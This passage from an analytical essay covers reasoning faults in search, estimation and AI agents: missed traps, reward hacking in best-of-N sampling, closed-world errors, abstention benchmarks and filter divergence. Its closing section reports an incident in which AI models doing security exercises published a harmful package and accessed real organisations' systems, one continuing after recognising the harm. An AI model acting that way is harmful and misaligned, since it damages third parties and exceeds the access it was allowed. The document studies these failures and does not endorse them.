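Quick endings protect minimax, but they cause trouble for programs that sample lines of play instead of checking them all. The best-known method of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used. Its most popular form, UCT, builds a tree by repeating three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest value of (average result so far) + *c*√(log *n* / *nᵢ*). Here *n* is the number of visits to the position, *nᵢ* is the number of times the search has tried that move, and *c* sets how strongly the formula favours neglected moves. At the opponent's turns, the results count from the opponent's side.
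2. On reaching a new position, estimate its value, for instance by playing random moves to the end of the game.
3. Add that estimate to the running average of every position along the path.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best average, but averaging can hide a danger. Suppose that after a certain move the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins and 29 leave the game even. If a loss scores −1 and an even game 0, minimax scores the move −1, but sampling the replies equally gives an average of about −0.03. UCT is designed to correct this by trying the winning reply more and more often, and given unlimited time its values converge on those of minimax. But if the win also needs several exact follow-up moves, most of the sampled continuations miss them, and the winning reply scores about the same as the others.

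Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a trap if the opponent can force a win from it within a few moves. A trap's level is the depth of that forced win, and a minimax search one ply deeper than the level is certain to find the trap. Shallow traps turned out to be common in chess. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, the player could move into one in about 12% of the positions after 47 plies.

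The researchers then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find each trap. UCT recognised traps at level 3 but was likely to miss them at level 5 and above. On one board with a level-5 trap, it scored the losing move at −0.066, although the correct score was −1, and the move it ranked highest at −0.056. The researchers also started UCT inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax had needed, but its estimate was still above −0.15. It spent nearly 70% of its effort on positions deeper than the forced win it had failed to find.

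By the standard given earlier, this is a strong case of a reasoning fault, because another rule on the same machine found the trap with no more work. But the comparison has to cover the whole task. Minimax did better than UCT in chess but worse in Go, where it is rare for one line of play to end abruptly while another continues for dozens of moves.

More sampling can also make UCT's decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed this in artificial games where they could control how many of the alternatives to the best move were losing blunders. Their theorem covers the extreme case, in which every alternative loses. It requires a *c* of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments therefore matter more for practice than the theorem, and they found the same effect there under a wide range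 of conditions. They also used a strong chess program to judge real positions. In 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning.

### Picking the option that looks best

The amplification behind minimax pathology can occur whenever a system estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, even without a game or a tree. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest illustration, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who takes it at face value expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

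Adding options increases the gap because the winner is more likely to be the option with the most favorable error. If all the options are equal, the choice does no harm. In the last two columns of the table below, the options' true values differ, with the same spread as the errors.

| Number of options | Best estimate if all are worth 0 | Best estimate if true values vary | True value of that option |
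| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

When the options differ in true value, a wider search raises the disappointment from 1.1 to 2.3, but it also raises the true value of the chosen option. The wider search is still worthwhile here, even though its result looks twice as good as it is. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction revised some of their disappointment figures for unequal options but kept the general pattern that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

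The Bayesian remedy in their paper moves each estimate towards what options of this kind are usually worth, and moves noisier estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a second paper that used a similar analysis a year later and received only three citations in twenty years.

The correction can change which option looks best when some estimates are noisier than others. If all are equally noisy, it only lowers expectations. Suppose the options' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected value is the estimate divided by one plus the error variance, which gives 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B. A system that compared the raw estimates would choose A, even though B has the higher corrected value.

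Language-model developers run into this problem with best-of-*N* sampling. The model answers the same question *N* times, a second model called a reward model scores the answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Extra samples would never hurt if the reward model were perfect, but because it is imperfect, selecting for a high score can make the real result worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

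In an invented example, 30% of a model's answers are correct. The scorer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, except that one answer in 200 is wrong but has a quirk that gives it the top score. A single sample is right 30% of the time. With 16 samples, at least one is almost certainly correct and the quirk is probably absent, so the system is right about 92% of the time. With 200 samples, the quirk probably turns up, and accuracy falls to 37%. With 1,000, it is below 1%. The model and scorer stay the same throughout, and only the thoroughness of the search for a high-scoring answer changes.

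Real results show a similar rise and fall, though the fall is rarely as severe. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this pattern as the number of samples grew on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The paper's premise is that the scorer makes mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on, which a larger sample is more likely to include. Noise in the training data can have a similar effect. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Performance fell once *N* went above 16.

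Several remedies make the search less likely to choose an answer just because it scores highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimism, which broadly means marking down answers whose scores are doubtful, but warns that penalising every unusual answer would also throw out some that are better than usual. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer rule that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports a method that did better than standard best-of-*N* on the datasets where reward hacking occurred, while using substantially less computation. On those datasets, at least, a shortage of samples did not limit accuracy.

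### Exposing each fault

Raising the budget is an obvious first test, but the result depends on the fault. A deeper search removes one horizon error but may run into another further on. Minimax pathology and reward hacking get worse with more computation, and UCT missed some traps even at ten times the effort. An investigator therefore also needs to change how the system allocates its budget or scores its options.

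| Fault | Symptom | Change that would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon effect | A string of small sacrifices, with the same large loss at the end | Search the chosen line a few plies deeper, including quiet moves, and see whether the score drops sharply |
| Minimax pathology | Worse choices at greater depth, often with many moves tied on the same score | Run several depths on positions whose right answer is known, and plot accuracy against depth |
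| Missed trap | A sound-looking average for a move that loses by force within a few moves | Run a shallow search of every reply to that move |
| Optimizer's curse | Results that regularly fall short of the winning estimate | Score the winner again with fresh data or an independent scorer |
| Reward hacking in best-of-*N* | Scores that keep rising with *N* while accuracy falls | Vary *N* on questions with known answers |

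The second scorer has to make different mistakes from the first, because the same reward model would probably reward the same quirk again. A shallow search for traps has a similar limit, since it can miss a trap just below the depth where it stopped.

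## What do systems wrongly conclude from too little information?

Robots and software agents often have only a few examples or an incomplete record to work from, and they go wrong if they treat that information as complete. Searching the same material harder doesn't supply what is missing. A chess program, by contrast, has the rules and the whole board, so its mistakes come from how it searches and scores positions.

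### Generalising from a few cases

Atkinson uses the term "invalid logic" for overconfident conclusions drawn from too little experience, and he expects it near the limits of a system's competence. The system may then discount or discard new data that would have corrected it. He calls this an example of over-generalisation, in which a learning program ignores the features that distinguish one situation from another.

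The delivery robot that mistook a kerb for a shadow is a simple case. Suppose it saw 20 dark bands on its forty sunny trips and all 20 were shadows. The naive estimate divides the number of shadows by the number of dark bands, which implies that 100% of dark bands are shadows. But if only 86% were, the robot would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 20 shadows in a row.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, also cannot correct an estimate of exactly 100%. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability of 100% means infinite odds, which stay infinite when multiplied by any positive number. If the robot is certain of a shadow, it remains certain and drives on even when its range sensor returns a reading that is 100 times more probable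 at a drop than at a shadow.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it estimates the chance of another success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 21/22, or about 95%. The odds on a shadow are then 21 to 1, and the sensor reading changes them to 21 to 100. The probability of a shadow falls to 17%, so the robot has good reason to stop. The rule takes almost no computation, so limited hardware doesn't justify reporting 100%.

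Laplace's rule treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, so it gives any event, even a far-fetched one, a 50% chance before the first trial. It also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. A thousand more sunny trips could push the estimate above 99%, but the robot would still have no evidence about overcast days, when a dark band is much less likely to be a shadow.

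Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, can give their highest probabilities to inputs that least resemble their training examples. Many of them calculate a score and convert it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a classifier has been trained to tell shadows from drops by how blurred the edge of the band is, and its score for "shadow" is the blur in millimetres minus 5. Its training examples had blurs between 1 and 9 millimetres. At 9 millimetres the score is 4 and the probability of a shadow is 98%. A puddle whose edge fades over 30 millimetres scores 25, which gives a probability of more than 99.99999% that it is a shadow. The probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the categories, not on whether it resembles any training example. The two probabilities must also add up to 1, so the classifier cannot answer "neither".

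### When "not found" means "no"

A system commits the fallacy fallacy when it fails to prove a claim and concludes that the claim is false. Atkinson thought that few existing systems, if any, distinguished false claims from those they couldn't prove from what they knew. But designers often treat the two alike on purpose, and sometimes they are right to do so.

Among 4,000 airports there are about 16 million possible routes, and airlines fly only a small fraction of them. A flight database that recorded every route without a flight would consist mostly of negatives. Programmers therefore use the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the database as false. (The open-world assumption treats a missing fact as unknown.) Negation as failure, which is built into programming languages such as Prolog, applies the same idea to proofs. For example, a program tries to prove that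 there is a direct flight from Denver to Oslo, and if every way of proving it fails, the program concludes that there isn't one.

This inference is sound if the record covers everything the question is about and the program searches all of it. A complete timetable for Denver airport meets the first condition, unlike a single airline's timetable.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models check what a record covers. One question asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown.

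The study's test set contains 2,500 pairs of such questions. Both questions in a pair list the same facts, but one source is complete and the other is partial, so a model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets one of each pair wrong. Models from three families often answered "no" when the evidence was partial. They did worst when the text only implied how much a source covered, because they often recognised complete sources but also mistook partial ones for complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced wrong "no" answers with needless "unknown" ones. The weakness persisted on real conference proceedings, though its size varied by model and prompt.

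Some agents apply the closed-world assumption to one place at a time. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household. When it opens a drawer, the simulator returns a complete list of the contents. If the mug isn't listed, the agent can conclude that it isn't in that drawer, but it draws no conclusion about the rest of the house. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) sets a stricter test for concluding from a log that somebody failed to meet an obligation. A checker must review every page of the log and find no sign that the person met it, and a deadline must be on record. Even then, the paper points out, the person may have met the obligation through a channel that the log didn't capture.

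The second condition, that the search runs to the end, is easy to overlook in software. Some proof attempts would run forever, so a practical program needs a time limit. If a planner returns an empty list both when it has ruled out every plan and when it runs out of time, the calling program can't distinguish the two cases. A separate code for timeouts would prevent this.

### What an empty search is worth

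A search that finds nothing is evidence that the thing is absent, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find the thing if it existed. Suppose that half of all programs have a security flaw, and that a scan detects 60% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 programs, 500 have a flaw, and the scan misses 200 of these. It finds nothing in those 200 or in the 500 programs without a flaw, so about 29% of the 700 programs in which it finds nothing have a flaw. If the scan detected 95% of flaws, it would miss only 25, and the share would fall to 25 in 525, or about 5%.

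In general, if *p* is the probability that a flaw exists before the search and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Detection rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

A timeout after a tenth of the search corresponds to the top row. It barely changes the probability that the thing exists, so a system that treats it as a "no" is using 0% where it should use 47%. The right-hand column shows that when something was very likely to exist, even a thorough search that fails to find it leaves real doubt about whether it exists.

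Repeating the search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If three independent scans with a 60% detection rate find nothing, the probability that the target is present falls from 50% to 6%, but it falls only to 29% if all three check the same lines in the same way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assumes independent attempts in its model of an office agent that searches earlier orders for a product specification. Each failure lowers the chance that the next search will succeed, until further searching is no longer worthwhile. The model excludes a starting probability of exactly 1, because an agent that was certain the specification was there would never stop searching. It also assumes that the agent knows or has estimated its detection rate, which may be the hardest number to get in practice.

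Language models can skip this weighing. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses a language model to check claims against evidence and warns that, without an explicit rule, such a checker confuses evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that refutes it. The paper's prompt therefore includes the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is too strong as a statement about probability, because finding nothing is strong evidence of absence when the search had a 95% chance of detecting its target. But the rule is sensible for a checker that has a fixed set of documents and no estimate of how likely they were to mention the claim.

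### Conclusions that a system can take back

In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. But a new premise can invalidate a conclusion drawn from the absence of information. If an airline starts flying from Denver to Oslo, a program that had concluded there was no such flight must drop that conclusion, along with anything it inferred from it. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic.

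A truth maintenance system is a component that records why a program believes each thing it believes, so that the program can withdraw a belief when the reason for it disappears. Jon Doyle developed an early one in the late 1970s. In a system like his, each belief has one or more justifications. A justification lists the other beliefs that the program must hold and those that it must not hold. The delivery robot might store the following:

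| Belief | Justified if the robot believes | And does not believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The courtyard is passable | The map shows a path through it | The courtyard is closed |
| The parcel will arrive by 3 pm | The courtyard is passable | – |
| The battery will last (first reason) | The courtyard is passable | – |
| The battery will last (second reason) | The battery is full | – |

Suppose that a notice then arrives to say that the courtyard is closed.

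1. The system adds the closure as a new belief.
2. It looks up the justifications that required the absence of that belief. The only justification for "the courtyard is passable" now fails, so the system withdraws the belief.
3. It follows the links onward and withdraws the 3 pm arrival as well. It keeps the belief about the battery, which has a second reason.

If the notice turns out to be a mistake, the system can restore the withdrawn beliefs without working them out again. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system can also use the links to trace both back to the assumptions behind them.

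A truth maintenance system takes memory and some computation, and it works only for beliefs whose reasons the program recorded. If a program stores "no flaw exists" after a scan without recording that the conclusion came from the scan, a later report that the scanner was faulty won't make it retract the conclusion. A language-model agent usually has no truth maintenance system. Its earlier conclusions are sentences in its context window, and they stay there even after the reasons for them are gone.

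### Questions without an answer

Researchers can test whether a language model notices missing information by asking it a question that doesn't provide enough to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Some are maths and science problems from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A model counts as abstaining if it says that it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question.

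Among 20 models tested, larger ones abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and the drop appeared even in maths and science. Raising the thinking budget of one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable maths problems and less often on another. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A shortage of computation therefore doesn't explain the fault, at least in s1.1.

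Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, looked more closely at what happens when a problem lacks a necessary premise. They built four test sets:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as a request for the value of ln(*a* + *b*)
- 300 school problems with the wrong question attached, such as a story about cookies that ends by asking how many pencils someone has
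- 582 problems from GSM8K with one necessary number removed
- 58 competition problems with a premise removed

The table gives some of their results on the GSM8K problems. The first two models are ordinary language models and the rest are reasoning models.

| Model | Abstained when a number was missing | Average tokens, number missing | Average tokens, complete problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
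| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

None of these models abstained on more than 1.4% of the complete problems, so they weren't abstaining at random. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, yet all except o1 abstained much less often than the ordinary models.

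The reasoning models had often spotted the difficulty. In 95.5% of its chains of thought on these problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average at about the second step. It then kept re-reading the question and guessing what the user meant, and usually gave an answer anyway. The 95.5% figure may overstate how often R1 had identified the gap, because a passing doubt is weaker than a conclusion and another language model did the labelling. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so.

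Training is a more plausible root cause than a lack of tokens. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, the model wrote longer answers and abstained less often. Kirichenko and colleagues followed another model through its training stages and found that abstention worsened at the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. They suspect that this kind of reward pushes models towards definite answers. If so, changing the reward should improve abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such an improvement, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer.

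The models in both 2025 papers are now old, but newer ones still have difficulty. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%, with Astra's the highest. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average and 11 at most. The models therefore differed far more in how readily they answered than in how they responded to the missing answer. Ignorance may partly explain the small increase, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing.

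### Agents that search and still get it wrong

An agent with a search tool can search for missing information. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested whether this helps on 889 questions that need two to five steps, one of which is impossible. They gave ten recent models up to eight searches of a copy of Wikipedia, with thinking modes switched off. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, correctly declined to answer and gave the right reason 42.9% of the time. Nine of the ten models did worse on this measure with search than without it.

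That comparison makes search look more harmful than it was. A run that used up its eight searches without answering counted as a failure, although it reached no false conclusion. Search reduced the share of made-up answers for eight of the ten models. For GLM-5.1 the share fell from 74.6% to 35.5%, while 50.4% of its runs ended with no answer. But with search, every model lost at least a fifth of the correct refusals it had made without it. The models did best on questions with false premises, which a retrieved page can contradict directly. When the question left out a necessary detail, no model declined correctly more than 11.6% of the time.

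Agents also make the opposite error of concluding, after a brief search, that something doesn't exist. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) set agents 103 research tasks, such as identifying a paper from a vague description, and every task had an answer. When agents found no immediate match, they often concluded that no answer existed and stopped after a few attempts, without trying other wordings. The paper gives examples of this but no count. Systems that searched more also scored higher, but they differed in other ways, so the extra searching may not be the reason. Some agents that kept searching without success invented details to make a partial match fit.

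*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) counts how often an agent fails at each stage of finding a particular paper. With the method it calls raw search, the agent failed on 61.7% of 540 questions without the paper ever appearing in its results. The search therefore found the paper at most 38% of the time, so if an agent had thought a paper 50% likely to exist, an empty result should lower that estimate to no less than 38%. Keyword search reduced these failures to 11.9%, but correct answers rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. On another 277 questions (51.3%), keyword search returned the paper, but the agent failed without trying to open it. The agent filled its context window in 143 of these runs, reached its turn limit in 24, and stopped on its own in the other 110. Limited resources thus ended about 60% of these runs, though a larger limit might not have led the agent to open the right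 paper. The counts cover failures of every kind, so they don't show how often an agent claimed that the paper didn't exist.

Benchmarks differ on what an agent must do before it may claim that something doesn't exist. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) includes tasks about invented reports, in which the agent should conclude that a report doesn't exist after a broad search finds no reference to it. That conclusion is reliable only if the search was thorough, and an agent could earn the same credit for a lucky guess. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) also scores the search. One question is whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident at a company. The correct answer may be no, but it earns only 30% of the marks. The other 70% depend on whether the agent's tool calls show that it looked where a review would be. In one of Flynt's case studies, two language models acting as judges gave a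 plausible response at least 0.85 out of 1. The agent had never retrieved the document that its answer depended on, and GroundEval scored the response at zero.

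## Why would a system trust its own estimate over its sensors?

A correct sensor reading can have almost no effect on what a system concludes. Atkinson calls this fault solipsism and attributes it to the ways engineers manage uncertainty. Sensors are noisy, so a robot that accepted every reading in full would move erratically. Engineers therefore have the robot discount its readings somewhat, but it can discount them too much. Atkinson considers this most dangerous where it undermines limits that people have placed on the machine's behaviour.

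He names no algorithm, but a standard one shows how the fault arises.

### A filter with one variable

The Kalman filter is a common method for tracking the position of spacecraft, aircraft and robots. For a single quantity it stores an estimate and a variance, *P*, which states how wrong the estimate is likely to be. A variance is a squared error, so a *P* of 4 means that the estimate is typically off by about 2 metres. Suppose that the delivery robot uses such a filter to track how far it has driven along a straight path. The filter repeats two steps:

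1. Predict: add the distance the wheels have turned to the estimate, and add a small amount *Q* to *P* because wheels slip.
2. Correct: take a position reading with error variance *R*, and move the estimate towards it by the fraction *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*). Then reduce *P* to (1 − *K*)*P*.

The fraction *K* is called the gain. If *P* is much larger than *R*, the gain is close to 1 and the estimate moves nearly all the way to the reading. If *P* is much smaller, the estimate barely moves. This is right when *P* is accurate, because a good estimate shouldn't jump 10 metres whenever a satellite receiver glitches.

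The system gives its sensors too little weight when *P* is too small. Suppose the estimate is 50 metres, the robot is really at 60, and a sensor with *R* = 1 correctly reads 60. If *P* is 0.01, the gain is about 0.0099 and the estimate moves by 0.1 metres. If *P* is 100, which is realistic for an estimate that is 10 metres off, the gain is 0.99 and the estimate moves by 9.9 metres.

Engineers call the first case filter divergence. The filter's stated uncertainty is far below its real error, so it gives correct measurements too little weight. More readings reduce the error only slowly. If the robot stands still and *Q* is zero, halving the error takes 100 correct readings, and getting within a metre takes 900. *P* also keeps falling, and after 100 readings it corresponds to a typical error of 7 centimetres, while the real error is 5 metres.

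*P* can fall like this because its formula doesn't use the values of the readings. It depends only on how many readings have arrived and on the figures the designer entered for *Q* and *R*. A hundred readings lower *P* by the same amount whether they contradict the estimate or confirm it.

A designer can cause the problem by setting *Q* too low. With *Q* at 0.0001, *P* settles at about 0.01 before each reading, however badly the wheels are slipping on wet leaves. Raising *Q* to 0.01 raises the long-run gain to about 0.095, so an error halves every seven readings. But when the wheels grip well enough for the lower value to be accurate, the higher value makes the estimate noisier, raising the typical error from 0.10 to 0.22 metres.

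### When the filter throws the reading away

Many filters also have a gate, a rule that rejects any reading too far from the estimate. A common limit is 3√(*P* + *R*), which is three times the filter's calculated standard deviation for the difference between the reading and the estimate. If *P* and *R* are accurate and the errors are normally distributed, the gate discards only about 0.3% of good readings, and it protects the robot from grossly wrong ones, such as those caused by a satellite signal bouncing off a building.

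| | Overconfident filter | Honest filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated variance *P* | 0.01 | 100 |
| Correction from a reading 10 metres away, without a gate | 0.1 metres | 9.9 metres |
| Largest gap the gate allows | 3.0 metres | 30.1 metres |
| Effect of the gate on that reading | Rejects it | Accepts it |

The overconfident filter would eventually have recovered without a gate, but the gate makes it discard the correct reading every time. It can then recover only if *P* keeps growing by *Q* at each step while the filter rejects readings. A reading 10 metres from the estimate passes the gate once *P* reaches about 10.1. At ten readings a second, that takes under two minutes if *Q* is 0.01 and nearly three hours if *Q* is 0.0001.

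Limited computation does not cause the fault in this example. The filter needs a few multiplications per reading, and a faster processor would only make it reject the reading sooner.

### How cheap approximations produce false confidence

Computation matters more in how a system calculates its uncertainty. A real robot tracks many variables that affect one another in nonlinear ways, and Cooper's theorem gives reason to doubt that it can always compute exact probabilities fast enough. Engineers therefore use approximate methods that need less computation, and three common ones can make the system far more certain than the evidence supports.

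One reason is linearisation, in which the extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate. Suppose a robot drives 100 metres with a heading that is typically off by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Its progress along the path is 100 cos *θ* metres, where *θ* is the heading error. The cosine curve is flat at *θ* = 0, so the filter calculates that heading errors don't affect progress. If we ignore wheel slip, it estimates progress of exactly 100 metres, with zero variance. Actual progress averages 98.0 metres and typically varies by 2.8 metres. Because the filter's variance is zero, its gain is also zero, so even a perfect position reading doesn't change the estimate.

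The filter could avoid this mistake by calculating the robot's progress for three headings, one straight ahead and one about 20 degrees to either side, and weighting them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. That yields 98.0 metres with a typical variation of 2.8 metres, which matches the true figures. The method needs only a couple of extra cosines, so limited computation does not normally justify the mistake.

Particle filters fit Atkinson's conjecture better. They represent uncertainty with a set of guesses, called particles. After each reading, the filter draws a new set at random from the old one, favouring guesses that fit the reading. Suppose the robot could be in either of two identical corridors, and the filter has ten particles, five in each. The readings fit both corridors equally well, so the probability should stay at 50%. But a random draw might produce six and four, and the next draw starts from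 that imbalance. On average, all ten particles end up in one corridor within 15 draws, and the filter then gives that corridor a probability of 100% without any evidence. If it is the wrong corridor, later readings can't correct the error, because no particle is left in the right one to copy. Using more particles takes more computation but slows this drift. With 1,000 particles it takes about 1,400 draws, by which time the robot may well have passed something that distinguishes the corridors.

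Loopy belief propagation is a shortcut for estimating probabilities in a Bayesian network. Each variable sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence it has received, and they combine the summaries and pass them on. The result is exact if only one path connects any two variables. In a network with loops, the same evidence can arrive by two routes and be counted twice. For example, if a drop and a shadow start out equally likely and a camera image favours the drop by 4 to 1, the probability of a drop should be 80%. If two intermediate variables each pass on that evidence and the program treats their messages as independent, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 94%. Running more rounds doesn't remove the duplicate. The method still works well in many applications, including the decoding of error-correcting codes, but the confidence it reports needs checking against results.

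### Tests, resets and the cost of a reset

A filter can check *P* by comparing the expected and actual gaps between its predictions and the sensor readings. If *P* and *R* are right, the squared gap divided by (*P* + *R*) averages 1, and the sum of this ratio over ten readings should stay below 18.3 about 95% of the time. For the overconfident filter in the example, the sum would be around 1,000. The test has to include the readings that the gate rejected, because the gate only accepts readings whose gaps are small enough to look consistent with *P* and *R*.

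A high score shows that the estimate and the sensor disagree more than they should, either because the estimate is wrong or because the sensor is stuck at the wrong value. The usual response is to reset the filter by raising *P* to something like 100, so that the next reading moves the estimate most of the way to the sensor's value. This repairs a wrong estimate, but if the estimate was right and the sensor had failed, it introduces an error of 9.9 metres.

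The better choice depends on which failure is more common and which does more harm. If, for illustration, the estimate drifts this far on one trip in 100 and the sensor fails on one trip in 1,000, drift is ten times as likely as sensor failure, and a reset would be right about 91% of the time. A sensor of a different kind could show more reliably whether the estimate or the disputed sensor is wrong. The system could also run two filters, one that accepts the disputed sensor and one that ignores it, until later evidence favours one of them. This doubles the computation, a trivial increase for one variable, but helps only if the evidence arrives in time.

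### The lander that stopped 5 kilometres up

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lunar lander in April 2023 after the lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes the failure. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. According to SpaceNews, its computer calculated altitude using an inertial measurement unit, which senses the craft's own motion, and also received altitude readings from a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground. The two altitudes agreed at first.

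The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude correctly jumped as the ground dropped away. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude readings from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

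ispace doesn't say whether the estimator was a Kalman filter, nor does it explain why the final error was about 2 kilometres larger than the cliff. But the rule worked like the gate described above. For a gap of 3 kilometres to pass a limit of three standard deviations, the software would have had to expect typical gaps of a kilometre. That would be an odd allowance for a flight over a plain, which is what the mission originally involved. SpaceNews reports that the first landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. The company moved the site after the critical design review in February 2021, to increase the mission's value to itself and its customers.

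ispace included the guard deliberately, "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure", according to Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer. If the rangefinder had really failed, the guard might have saved the lander. However, the designers had not tested it on the new route. ispace ran many landing simulations, but concluded that they did not adequately include the terrain along the way. A simulation that included the crater rim could have exposed the problem before the landing attempt.

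There was also late evidence against the estimate, because the craft was still descending after its estimated altitude reached zero. The software could have treated the missing touchdown as a reason to consult the rangefinder again, with hardly any extra computation. In its account, ispace doesn't address whether enough fuel would have remained for a second approach.

### Models that had been told they were in a simulation

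A language-model agent has no stated variance, but it too has to combine its existing estimate with new information. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a case where this went badly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to find a piece of information hidden on another machine.

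According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The models hadn't broken out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. They started with a false statement from a source they had reason to trust, then encountered evidence against it. Their beliefs are known mainly from their chains of thought, which may not show what caused their actions.

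Early on, while Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, it met a check against automated sign-ups. It wrote that this looked like the real internet and that publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But in the same passage it went back to believing it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities behind the websites' security certificates, and it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. (Training data end before a model is released, which may be why a correct date looked wrong.) It published the package, and 15 real systems ran it. Automated security scanners were among those that installed it, and the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

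The other two models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real but didn't stop in any of them, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model treated real machines as simulated for most of its run, then recognised that one had no connection to the exercise and stopped.

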